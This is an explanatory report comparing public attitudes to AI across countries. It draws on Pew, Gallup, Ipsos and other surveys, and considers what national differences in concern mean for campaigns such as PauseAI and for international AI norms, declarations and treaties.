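# Public attitudes to AI across countries, and what they mean for global AI norms and treaties

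## What is the claim, and what does a reader need to know first?

Public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) differ widely between countries. Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI, while people in much of Asia, Latin America and Africa tend to be more hopeful. In a survey by the polling firm Ipsos, 64% of respondents across Asia Pacific said that using AI products and services excited them, against 29% in North America, according to GZERO Media's *Welcome to the new digital divide* (2026). Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* shows that other English-speaking countries share some of this worry.

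In the United States, some of this worry has turned into political action. Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban on data centres (the large computing sites that train and run AI models) in June 2026, and New York State put a one-year moratorium on permits for large ones in July. Backlash here means opposition through protests, bans or votes, not just telling a pollster that AI makes you nervous.

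Some campaigners conclude from this contrast that AI needs a movement in many countries, as climate change did. They argue that international rules on AI need governments willing to sign and keep them, and that governments act when their own citizens push. In their view, much of that push now comes from the United States, and a backlash confined to one country cannot support global rules. Waging Nonviolence (2025), an outlet that covers protest movements, notes that decades of grassroots climate organising came before Greta Thunberg's solitary protest in 2018 grew into school strikes around the world. David Kyler (2026), an American opponent of AI, welcomes the bills before Congress in *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* but argues that only a global treaty would make a difference.

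Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes give the fullest statement of the claim in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Fournes runs PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide halt to the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They argue that a treaty needs political will in enough countries, including at least one with the standing to convene the others, and that this political will has to come from organised citizens. They concede that governments agreed a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it, but argue that AI is different because companies and governments have such strong reasons to press on.

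### Two things "a weaker backlash" can mean

The phrase "weaker American backlash" is ambiguous, and each meaning gives a different account of how international rules might fail.

The claim can mean that the backlash in other countries is weaker than the American one. A government whose voters like AI, or seldom think about it, gains little at home by signing rules that might slow AI down. Those governments matter even if they host no frontier developer, because they can put pressure on the ones that do. David Gould, a volunteer with PauseAI's Australian branch, says Australia has fairly good relations with the US and trades heavily with China, so it has some capacity to influence both. He first put the chance of a treaty to pause AI at about 15%, and has since raised his estimate, though it is still well below 50%.

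Opposition to AI exists even in countries where it is weaker. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, describes communities mobilising against large data centres in a growing number of countries. In the Indian city of Visakhapatnam, activists marched against a planned Google complex under the banner "We cannot drink DATA", a reference to the strain on local water.

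The phrase can also mean that the American backlash fades. That would reduce pressure on the US government, which arguably matters most because, as PauseAI points out, virtually all the leading AI companies are in the United States. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* goes further and argues that a ban in the United States alone, or even in California alone, could halt the development of cutting-edge models. If that is right, a loss of interest among American voters would do more damage than indifference in a country with no frontier developers. American withdrawal can also weaken the bodies through which other states cooperate. Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, argues that recent American exits from climate accords and the World Health Organization have already done so.

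Both could be true, but they call for different remedies. Organisers in Asia or Latin America could make up for a weak backlash outside the United States, though they could do much less about an American backlash that had died down.

### Worry in a poll and pressure on a government

A poll answer records how someone feels about AI, but it doesn't show whether they would change their vote over it or which rules they would support. People can also want oversight without trusting a particular overseer, so Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed Americans about both in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*.

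Governments can therefore set such answers aside with few consequences, and some have. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, notes that the Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown despite this because, the president said, "whoever wins AI, wins". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, complains of a similar gap between public opinion and policy in Europe, where the British AI bill has stalled and EU lawmakers have delayed and trimmed key parts of the AI Act.

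Da Rui and Fournes explain the gap with an imagined member of the European Parliament. A policy expert briefs her on the dangers of frontier AI and more or less convinces her, but she does nothing. To act, she would have to use political capital, pick a fight with an industry that her own government is courting, and get ahead of colleagues who prefer to wait. Her constituents write to her about other things. If she had instead received a steady stream of letters for six months from voters who care about AI and will remember it at the next election, she would have the political support to act on the same briefing.

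The number of letters matters, as does the trouble people took to send them, but the letters need not be well written. The two campaigners borrow this idea from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that a movement gets political leaders' attention through its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Industry lobbyists are few, well funded and persistent, and compared with their efforts, scattered private concern amounts to "virtually no pressure".

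Campaigners offer one real case. At their Brussels conference in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with their position and asked for more public support. She is only one politician, and the people who reported this were raising money to build the constituency she asked for. Still, it is familiar in democratic politics for politicians to wait for organised public support before they act. Campaigners tend to overstate this, since politicians who read polls as forecasts of the next election may move before anyone organises.

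The mechanism also depends on people being free to organise. China's one-party system makes it very difficult to build political opposition to data centres, as GZERO Media observes, so a lack of visible opposition there is poor evidence of consent.

### Norms, declarations and treaties

"International rules" covers several instruments, and they ask different things of domestic politics.

A norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies should behave, and it may have no legal force. States that break it damage their reputation or lose the trust of others. The campaign statement *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives the rejection of human reproductive cloning as an example from outside AI. Within AI, a norm may be forming that developers should report serious incidents quickly. New York's RAISE Act sets a window of about 72 hours and China's frameworks also require rapid reporting,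 according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. These are domestic laws or policies that bind no other country, but they share the expectation that a company should promptly report, say, an autonomous cyberattack that caused harm.

A non-binding declaration is a text that governments agree to and publish without any legal duty to follow it. The best-known one on AI is the Bletchley Declaration, agreed at the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023.

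A treaty is a written agreement that binds, under international law, the states that ratify it. To ratify a treaty is to formally accept it, often after a vote in the legislature. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States signed that month, but this did not make the terms binding, because the convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. A small group of ministers can agree a declaration over a weekend, but a treaty often needs the approval of legislators who answer to voters, which gives the public a formal way to influence whether it is ratified.

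A binding treaty mainly adds common rules. Without them, a company can move to whichever country is least strict, and countries may loosen their rules to attract it. But a binding treaty is not always demanding. The Paris Agreement on climate change is legally binding and has more than 190 parties, yet it lets each country choose its own target. Many scholars praise this feature, according to Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*.

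Softer instruments usually come before treaties, which are slow to negotiate and ratify. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) judged treaties impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. It expected early progress to come from declarations and norms, which international organisations could gradually build into their work. Treaties can also start small. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes a handful of countries opening negotiations and others joining later, and cites as precedents the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

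### Why each state gains by carrying on

All of these instruments face the same difficulty. Suppose two states, A and B, lead in frontier AI, and each can either hold back or carry on. Suppose also that A most wants to carry on while B holds back, because A would then take the lead. Its second choice is for both to hold back, its third is for both to carry on, and its last is to hold back alone.

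| | B holds back | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A's second choice | A's last choice |
| **A carries on** | A's first choice | A's third choice |

Whether B holds back or carries on, A does better by carrying on. The same is true for B, so both race and end up with their third choice, although each would have preferred that both hold back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Companies face it too. Fauchet (2026) writes in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, "Voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them."

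The trap depends on that order of preferences. If A fears an uncontrollable AI system more than it wants the lead, its first choice is for both to hold back, and it will do so as long as it trusts B to do the same. The obstacle is then mistrust. Da Rui and Fournes think that leaders of both types exist. Some stay in the race only because they expect a worse outcome if they drop out, and they need evidence that their rivals will stop. Others are willing to gamble, and only a binding rule will restrain them. Da Rui and Fournes want a treaty that addresses both types through a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, with inspections to show who is complying and a standing body to enforce it.

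Public pressure changes what a leader wants. A president who would lose an election by racing has less to gain from the lead. But if voters press only A, B's preferences stay the same, and A risks holding back alone, the outcome it likes least. This is the simplest form of the worry about a weak backlash abroad. If the American backlash fades, A also loses its own reasons for restraint.

### Whether AI needs international rules at all

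The usual case for international AI rules starts from the fact that AI crosses borders more easily than law does. Only a few countries develop the most advanced systems and chips, but governments cannot easily keep many of the resulting models inside their borders. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that states need common rules, and a backstop for cases where a government cannot or will not regulate its own developers. The feared harms include cyberattacks, easier access to biological weapons and, in the most extreme case, systems that escape human control. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Harold Hongju Koh and Walton, 2026) responds to such warnings from the heads of AI companies by calling for urgent legal work across borders. Concern about catastrophic risk had also put AI at the top of the agenda for a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping,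 according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

The Trump administration does not accept the case. It treats AI as a contest with China that the United States should win, with whatever guardrails it chooses for itself. Some who do want a halt think it could begin without a treaty. PauseAI notes that nearly all the chips used to train AI models are designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC on machines from ASML, so a stop at any of the three would stall the whole industry. It sees an American ban as another possible start. But it also thinks no country will hold back for long while its rivals carry on, so these routes look more like ways to begin a halt than substitutes for an agreement.

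Governments also disagree about what the rules should be for. Policymakers in poorer countries have tended to stress the opportunities AI offers for development. The most prominent international initiatives have mostly dealt with its dangers, and few of these policymakers have had a place in them. A government in that position may strongly want international rules on AI, but want them to provide a share of the computing power and skills rather than limit what the leading companies can build.

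## How do attitudes to AI differ between countries?

Americans are among the most worried about AI in international polls, and in 2025 Italians, Australians, Brazilians and Greeks were about as concerned. The gap between these countries and less worried ones, such as South Korea or Nigeria, depends a good deal on how pollsters word the question and, in poorer countries, on which people they manage to reach.

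### Concern and excitement in 25 countries

The most detailed country figures come from Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers 28,333 adults surveyed in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans surveyed that June. Pew drew samples meant to represent each country's adults, but its methods varied. Interviewers telephoned people in Canada, Japan, South Korea and ten European countries, and met them in person in ten others, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria. In the United States and Australia, Pew used standing panels whose members mostly answer online.

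Pew first defined AI in one sentence as something designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. It asked whether people had heard a lot, a little or nothing about AI, then whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The last option, a middle answer that draws people away from both sides, was the most popular. Across the 25 countries, a median of 42% of adults chose it, while 34% were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited.

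| % of adults, 2025 | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Concerned, among those who took a side | Had heard nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 83 | 5 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 2 | 81 | 9 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 | 83 | 30 |
| Britain | 39 | 46 | 13 | 2 | 75 | 10 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | 5 | 70 | 43 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 | 63 | 4 |
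| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 | 55 | 32 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 | 54 | 35 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 | 42 | 21 |
| China | not surveyed | | | | | |

Australia (49%) and Greece (47%) rank near the top with the United States, Italy and Brazil. The order within that group is not meaningful, because only three points separate the five countries. Outside the United States, Pew interviewed about 1,200 people per country on average, which gives a margin of error of roughly three points either way.

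Concern about AI does not divide neatly between the West and other countries, or between America and other countries. About the same share of adults were mainly concerned in Germany (29%), Sweden (31%), Japan (28%), South Africa (30%) and Kenya (31%). Among rich countries alone, the share ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy.

The English-speaking countries resemble one another. In Canada, 45% of people were mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited, so 83% of Canadians who took a side were concerned. The share was the same among Americans, 79% among Australians and 75% among Britons. Public First, a British polling firm, found a similar pattern when it asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. According to GZERO Media (2026), the balance of answers was most negative in the United States and Canada and most positive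 in Nigeria.

Pew's 2026 survey had similar results. A Russian news agency's summary, АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), lists Australia as the most concerned country at 53%, followed by the United States and Brazil at 52% and Canada at 50%. The agency is a minor outlet, but its American figure matches Pew's published figure.

National totals do not show that young Americans are unusually concerned about AI. In most countries, worry about AI is concentrated among older people. In Greece in 2025, 59% of adults aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, against 18% of those under 35. The figures were 60% and 32% in Brazil, 58% and 34% in Italy, and 54% and 47% in the United States. Older Americans were slightly less concerned than older Greeks, Brazilians, Italians or Australians, but young Americans were more concerned than young adults in any of the other 18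 countries where Pew found a clear age gap. Young Australians came closest, at 42%. By 2026 concern was also growing among the young in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia, according to АПН, so this difference may be shrinking.

### Richer and poorer countries

Concerns about AI are "especially widespread in high-income countries", according to Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). Pew's survey of 37 countries, published on 17 September 2026, found that a median of 37% of adults were mainly concerned about AI and 41% were equally concerned and excited (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026). The median share who were mainly concerned was 34% in 2025, but Pew has since added a dozen countries, so the difference doesn't show that concern rose.

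In 2025, concern about AI was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones, but the gap was smaller than the usual contrast between an anxious rich world and a hopeful poor one implies. The median share of adults who were mainly concerned was 36% across the 16 high-income countries and 31% across the nine middle-income ones, using the World Bank's grouping by national income per person. The median share who were mainly excited was about 16% in both groups. The groups differed more in the share who gave no answer, with a median of 2% in the high-income countries and 10% in the middle-income ones.

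In this survey, people in middle-income countries were a little less worried than people in rich ones and no more excited. A University of Melbourne and KPMG study of 47 countries found a wider difference in trust, with people in emerging economies more willing to trust AI systems than people in advanced ones. Trust differs from excitement, since a person may trust a tool without finding it exciting.

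Rich and poor countries differ more sharply over AI's effect on jobs. In 2026, Pew asked people whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years. In 34 of the 37 countries, people expecting fewer jobs outnumbered those expecting more. The median shares were 46% for fewer jobs, 9% for more, 13% for little difference and 25% unsure. South Koreans and Australians were the most likely to expect fewer jobs, at 76% each, followed by Americans at 71%.

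Nigeria was the only country where more people expected job gains from AI than job losses, at 27% against 26%. In Thailand and the Philippines, the most common answer was "not sure". In many of the middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect losses, and TechSpot attributes much of that gap to greater uncertainty among people with less money and schooling. In poorer countries, many people who did not predict job losses made no prediction.

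South Korea tops that list even though it was the least concerned country when Pew asked about AI in daily life in 2025. South Koreans were also the most likely in 2026 to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, at 54% according to АПН. South Koreans can evidently like having AI in daily life and still expect it to destroy jobs, so the general question is a poor guide to what people in a given country would support or oppose.

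### What the middle option does to the comparison

So many people choose the middle option that the size of the gap between two countries depends on how the analyst counts those answers. The United States and South Korea are a good example because they are near opposite ends of the scale.

In June 2026, 52% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were mainly excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. In South Korea in 2025, the figures were 16%, 61% and 22%.

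One way to compare the United States and South Korea is to leave out people who were equally concerned and excited about AI. In the United States, 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited, so 85% of those who took a side were concerned. In South Korea, 16% were more concerned and 22% more excited, so the share was 42%. Another way is to count everyone whose concern was at least as strong as their excitement, which gives 89% of Americans and 77% of South Koreans.

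| Measure | United States, 2026 | South Korea, 2025 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned, all adults | 52% | 16% | 36 |
| Mainly concerned, among those who took a side | 85% | 42% | 43 |
| At least as concerned as excited | 89% | 77% | 12 |

All of these are correct. The gap is 43 points or 12, depending on a choice that headlines seldom mention. The different survey years hardly matter, because with the American figures from 2025 the gaps would be 34, 41 and 11 points.

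The best measure depends on what people mean when they choose "equally concerned and excited." Some may have strong feelings in both directions. Others may have no strong feelings and choose it because Pew did not offer "neither." Survey researchers have long found that people in East Asia pick middle answers more often than Americans do on many subjects, which would make South Korea (61% in the middle) and Japan (55%) look calmer than they are. But the middle answer is also common in Germany (53%).

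Campaigners have most reason to learn more about the middle group. Six in ten South Koreans said they felt both some concern and some excitement about AI, and reporting only the 16% leaves them out.

### Why Gallup found optimism where Pew did not

Less than a week after Pew's 2026 report, the American pollster Gallup published results that seemed to contradict it. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. In 2025, Pew had found that "more excited than concerned" was not the most common answer in any of the 25 countries it surveyed.

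The two statements differ partly because they are based on different comparisons. In Pew's survey, excitement had to beat both concern and the middle option to be the most common answer, and the middle option received more than a third of answers in every country surveyed. Gallup compared only positive feelings with negative ones.

The middle option cannot account for the whole difference, however. Even if we ignore it, more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned in only two of Pew's 25 countries in 2025, Israel (29% to 21%) and South Korea (22% to 16%), still far short of 34 out of 37. According to TechSpot, Israel was the only such country in 2026.

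The choice of feelings probably explains more. Folha de S.Paulo's *Sete a cada dez pessoas estão otimistas com IA* (2026) reports that Gallup asked at least 1,000 people per country about particular emotions, and that on average 72% said they felt curious. Curiosity is much easier to admit to than excitement. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may be very curious about it, and may even be more curious for that reason. In Pew's survey she would have to weigh her feelings against each other, and would be counted as concerned. If a pollster asks about each emotion separately, her curiosity is also counted as a positive feeling.

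Gallup also asked some questions only of people who already knew about AI. In 25 of the 37 countries, most of these adults expected AI to improve their daily lives. Limiting the questions this way excludes few people in richer countries, but it would exclude about half of adults in India, where only 46% told Pew in 2025 that they had heard even a little about AI. The excluded people are probably less excited about AI, because Pew found that in many countries people who had heard a lot about it were more likely to be mainly excited. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

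Gallup's respondents were also more hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives than on their countries. Majorities of those aware of AI expected their own lives to improve in 25 of the 37 countries, but majorities expected a positive effect on the country as a whole in only 18. A government deciding whether to regulate AI might care more about the expected effect on the country.

Gallup and Pew find different levels of optimism but rank countries in a fairly similar order. Gallup's account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), notes high levels of worry in Western countries, and Folha de S.Paulo adds that worry is greatest in richer countries and acceptance widest in Asia. Because the two pollsters asked different questions and still produced similar rankings, the rankings deserve more trust than either pollster's totals.

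Pew's medians and the averages in the other surveys give each country the same weight, so Greece counts for as much as India. These totals therefore describe a typical country on the pollster's list, not the world as a whole.

### Ipsos, and the habit of agreeing

Many campaigners begin by contrasting an excited Asia with a nervous North America, a contrast that comes mostly from Ipsos. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth yearly edition of its AI Monitor, covers 32 countries. On average, people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about products and services that use AI and to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. Across all 32 countries, excitement and nervousness were almost equally common, and the same people often reported both. This supports the idea that many who choose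 Pew's middle option have mixed feelings rather than indifference.

Ipsos asks people how far they agree with separate statements about excitement and nervousness. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, and this tendency, which survey researchers call acquiescence or agreement bias, is stronger in some countries than in others. Pew's question avoids this problem.

Some people agree with any statement a pollster reads to them, which can distort comparisons between countries. Suppose that in each of two countries half the people are excited about AI and half are nervous. In the first, everybody answers according to their feelings, so a pollster records 50% excited and 50% nervous. In the second, 20 people in every hundred agree with any statement and the other 80 answer according to their feelings, so the pollster records 20 + 40 = 60% excited and also 60% nervous.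 The second country would look keener on AI to someone who saw only the excitement figures, and more afraid of it to someone who saw only the nervousness figures.

Agreement bias may widen the gap in excitement about AI between Asia Pacific and North America in the Ipsos figures, but it can't have produced the pattern by itself. If it had, Asia should also look more nervous, whereas Ipsos found more nervousness in Europe and North America.

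In the same survey, countries divided along similar lines over AI's environmental harm. On average, 49% of people thought AI's potential benefits outweighed this harm and 39% disagreed. Disagreement was more common in English-speaking countries and Western Europe.

### Driverless cars, surgery and jobs

When a survey asks about AI in general, one person may think of a chatbot and another of a robot weapon. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026), a study from NORC at the University of Chicago, avoids this problem by looking at particular uses. It draws on responses from about 42,000 people in 29 countries to the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes ask people in their own countries the same questions.

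In the average country, around 60% of adults were worried that machines and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. The share was about 43% in Finland, 68% in the United States and 82% in the Philippines, with Finland the lowest and the Philippines the highest. In the average country, 57% would be uncomfortable in a driverless car and about half would be uncomfortable with a robot operating on them. Americans were more uneasy than average about the cars and close to average about the surgery. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable with both.

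The Philippines had the highest level of concern on all of these questions, which is a reason to be cautious about treating "Asia" as a single category. Filipino answers also show how much wording matters, because people can worry about job losses without expecting them. On the jobs question here, 82% said they were worried that AI would take many jobs. When Pew asked whether AI would lead to more jobs or fewer, with "not sure" as an option, "not sure" was the most common Filipino answer.

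Bautista and colleagues also found that differences between countries account for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes to AI. The rest is variation among people in the same country, so a person's nationality is a rather weak guide to whether she worries about AI.

The national differences are not trivial, even though they account for only 6% of the total variance. The statistical model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a person is worried, and treats each person's answer as the sum of a national part and an individual part. The individual part is usually given a fixed variance of about 3.29, so a national part that makes up 6% of the total has a variance of about 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.46. If the average is 60% worried, a country one standard deviation below it has 49% worried and a country one standard deviation above it has 70%.

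The difference between national shares of 49% and 70% matters a lot politically to a government, but an organiser looking for supporters will find plenty of worried people in either country.

Countries collected their data at different times between late 2022 and early 2026, with the American interviews in 2024, which weakens comparisons between them. The earliest respondents answered around the time ChatGPT appeared, and the latest had lived with such tools for three years, so some of the apparent differences between countries may reflect when people were interviewed.

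### Who answers, and what they know about AI

Pollsters reach people differently in rich and poor countries, and this affects the comparison more than sampling error does. Ipsos mostly uses online panels, which can come close to representing the whole adult population in countries where nearly everyone is online. But in Brazil, China, India and Indonesia, panel members are more urban, better educated and more often online than the general public.

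Pew's findings suggest that online panels in poorer countries tend to overstate enthusiasm for AI, because they tend to leave out less educated people and lighter internet users, who are often more worried about it. In about half of the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI, and people who used the internet almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited.

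Brazil is probably the clearest case of surveys giving different pictures. Ipsos found Latin Americans on average more excited than Europeans, while Pew, interviewing Brazilians in person, found them as concerned as Americans. Ipsos asked about AI products and services, and Pew asked about AI in daily life generally. But who was surveyed may well matter more, since Pew found 48% of Brazilians mainly concerned, compared with 32% of those under 35.

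In-person surveys have a different problem, because many respondents have never heard of AI. Awareness tends to be higher in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.81 between income per person and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI. In 2025, 49% of Kenyans, 43% of Indonesians and 35% of Indians told Pew they had heard nothing about it.

Most people who had not heard of AI, or could not say whether they had, still gave an opinion on it. In Indonesia, 54% of adults had heard at least a little about AI, yet 95% said whether it made them concerned, excited or both. So at least 41% of Indonesian adults gave an opinion without having said they had heard of AI. The share was at least 42% in Kenya, at least 28% in India and about 4% in the United States.

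These people were reacting to the definition the interviewer had just read to them. Their answers may be sincere but are weakly held, and a scandal or a useful new app could change them quickly. Pew noted in 2026 that awareness was growing, so later surveys in the same countries may find quite different opinions.

The interview method may also bias the comparison in the other direction, making the United States look more worried relative to other countries. People tend to give gloomier answers online than to a live interviewer, who may seem to want a pleasant reply. The United States and Australia, the two countries where Pew used online panels, were both among the five most concerned. The method can't fully explain their high levels of concern, since Greeks and Italians interviewed by telephone and Brazilians interviewed face to face were just as worried, but it could account for a few points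 of the gap between the United States and countries such as Britain or Canada.

The effects of translation are harder to check. "Excited" has no exact counterpart in many languages. The nearest dictionary word in German, *aufgeregt*, can also mean nervous, which would make Pew's question nonsensical. An alternative, *begeistert*, means enthusiastic, which is stronger than "excited" in American English. Translation alone may account for differences of five or ten points between two language groups.

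### Which differences hold up

The United States, Canada and Australia remain near the worried end after all of these checks. Pew found this in 2025, and the reports of its 2026 survey repeat it. Public First found the same for the United States and Canada when it asked about society instead of daily life, and Gallup's and Ipsos' regional results are consistent with it. Americans are not uniquely worried, however, since Italians, Greeks and Brazilians were level with them in Pew's 2025 figures.

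The lower level of concern in India, Nigeria and South Korea also holds up, at least on general questions. Many Indians and Nigerians gave no answer, but even if all of them were concerned, the total would rise only to 45% in India and 44% in Nigeria, still below the 50% in the United States. In South Korea almost everyone answered, and the 34-point gap with the United States is far too wide for the interviewing method or a loose translation to explain.

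It is less clear that people in countries such as India, Nigeria and South Korea are enthusiastic about AI. In 2025 only 16% of Indians, 20% of Nigerians and 22% of South Koreans were mainly excited about it, against 10% of Americans. This gap is modest compared with the gap in concern. People in these countries are mostly less worried than Americans, have mixed feelings, or have not yet formed a view. The much higher figures for enthusiasm in Asia come from surveys that ask people whether they agree with a statement about AI products, or that count curiosity as enthusiasm.

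Latin American countries are not uniformly hopeful about AI. Brazil was as concerned as the United States in both of Pew's surveys, and in 2025 Argentina matched Britain, with 39% concerned. Mexico, at 35%, was close to the 25-country median. Attitudes also differ within sub-Saharan Africa. Among the Nigerians Pew interviewed in 2025, 24% were concerned and 20% excited, compared with 31% and 17% in Kenya and 30% and 18% in South Africa.

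The evidence is weakest for China, which with the United States leads the development of frontier AI. Pew did not survey it in 2025, and the 29 countries in the International Social Survey Programme data include Taiwan but not the mainland. Ipsos does poll there, and in its 2024 survey 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese respondents came from an online panel that overrepresents educated city-dwellers. They were also being asked about a technology their government promotes, in a country where criticising official policy can be risky.

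A 44-point gap probably reflects some real difference in attitudes. But Indonesia scored 80% on the same Ipsos question, and when Pew interviewed Indonesians in person a few months later, only 14% were mainly excited about AI and 32% were mainly concerned. No one has published a comparable check for China.

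## Why do people in some countries view AI more favourably?

The usual explanation, that AI threatens fewer jobs in poorer countries, is only partly right. In Pew's 2025 survey, wealthy South Korea was the least concerned country, while Brazil was about as concerned as the much richer United States. Researchers and journalists have also pointed to economic growth, trust in government, the presence of AI companies and data centres, limits on political opposition, and differences in age and familiarity with AI.

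Nearly all the evidence is correlational. Some studies compare national averages, but rich and poor countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters. Others compare people within a country, but patterns among individuals may not hold across countries. For example, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025) found that within many countries, better-informed people tend to be more excited about AI. Yet people in rich countries are, on average, both more aware of AI and somewhat more concerned about it.

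### Fewer jobs at risk

Generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code) could automate about one job in seven in rich countries but fewer than one in twenty in poorer ones, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). The potential gains are spread much more evenly between rich and poorer countries.

| Share of existing jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
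|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| AI could make much more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Jobs AI could boost for each job at risk | 3.6 | 1.3 |

The difference comes partly from the kinds of work people do. Rich countries have more clerks, and AI could change most of what a payroll clerk does but hardly affects a roofer, as the World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* explains.

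The Economics Observatory, a British site where economists write for the public, compared Ipsos polling with national income. In every country with an income per person below about $36,000, roughly the level of Malaysia or Chile, people expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. The most cautious countries were rich, such as the United States, Switzerland and Norway, though Singapore was both rich and very optimistic.

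The Economics Observatory also describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, which found less optimism about AI's economic effects in more developed countries. The study suggests three reasons. Poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise and make up for missing skills, workers in richer countries know more about information technology and its dangers, and generative AI automates service work, which richer countries do more of. Any of these would produce the same correlation with income, so it can't show which is right.

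Comparisons within countries give the jobs explanation mixed support. Pew found in 2026 that in many middle-income countries, wealthier and better-educated people, who are also more likely to do office work, are more likely to expect job losses. Morning Consult's *Gauging Global Consumers' Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that higher-income Americans are more likely than others to see AI as a threat. But on Pew's general question about AI in daily life, people with less education were more likely to be worried.

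Job exposure may therefore explain why people in rich countries such as South Korea expect job losses, but not how they feel about AI overall.

Young people's answers fit the explanation even less well. Trellis' *Global AI sentiment gap emerges between Gen Z in U.S. and China* reports a 2025 survey by the polling firm GlobeScan in 33 countries. Among Generation Z, 40% in both the United States and India called the dangers of AI "very serious", compared with 39% in Indonesia and South Africa, 24% in Germany, 13% in Italy and 12% in Japan. Trellis notes that very large numbers of young people are entering the job market in India, Indonesia and South Africa. Where many graduates compete for few office jobs, a small loss of such jobs could matter a great deal to them, even if AI hardly affects most of the country's workers.

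### Growth and hopes for the economy

People who have seen technology make their country richer may expect AI to do the same. GZERO Media gives this explanation for China, where three decades of rapid technological progress have raised living standards and the chip and electronics industries are a source of national pride. The explanation also fits South Korea, which went from poverty to wealth within the lifetimes of its older citizens.

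The cross-country evidence is weak. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) found that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those that most expected it to help their economies. But excitement and economic hope may both reflect the same optimism. Agreement bias could also raise both figures if Ipsos measures economic hope the way it measures excitement, by asking people whether they agree with a statement.

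Actual growth rates do not match attitudes to AI well. Italy and Greece have had long periods of stagnation or decline, and people there are worried. But Japan has grown slowly since the 1990s, and only 28% of Japanese adults were mainly concerned about AI in 2025. Australia went almost three decades without a recession before the pandemic, and the United States has outgrown most of Western Europe since the 2008 financial crisis, yet both are among the most worried countries. According to the World Bank, developing economies are going through their weakest average growth in three decades. If recent growth explained the hope in those countries, that hope should be fading by now.

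General faith in technology is a better-supported explanation. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 countries or territories. Optimism about science and technology in general was the strongest predictor of whether someone judged AI good for humanity. It was among the leading predictors in every national sample, while others, such as trust and education, varied in importance between countries.

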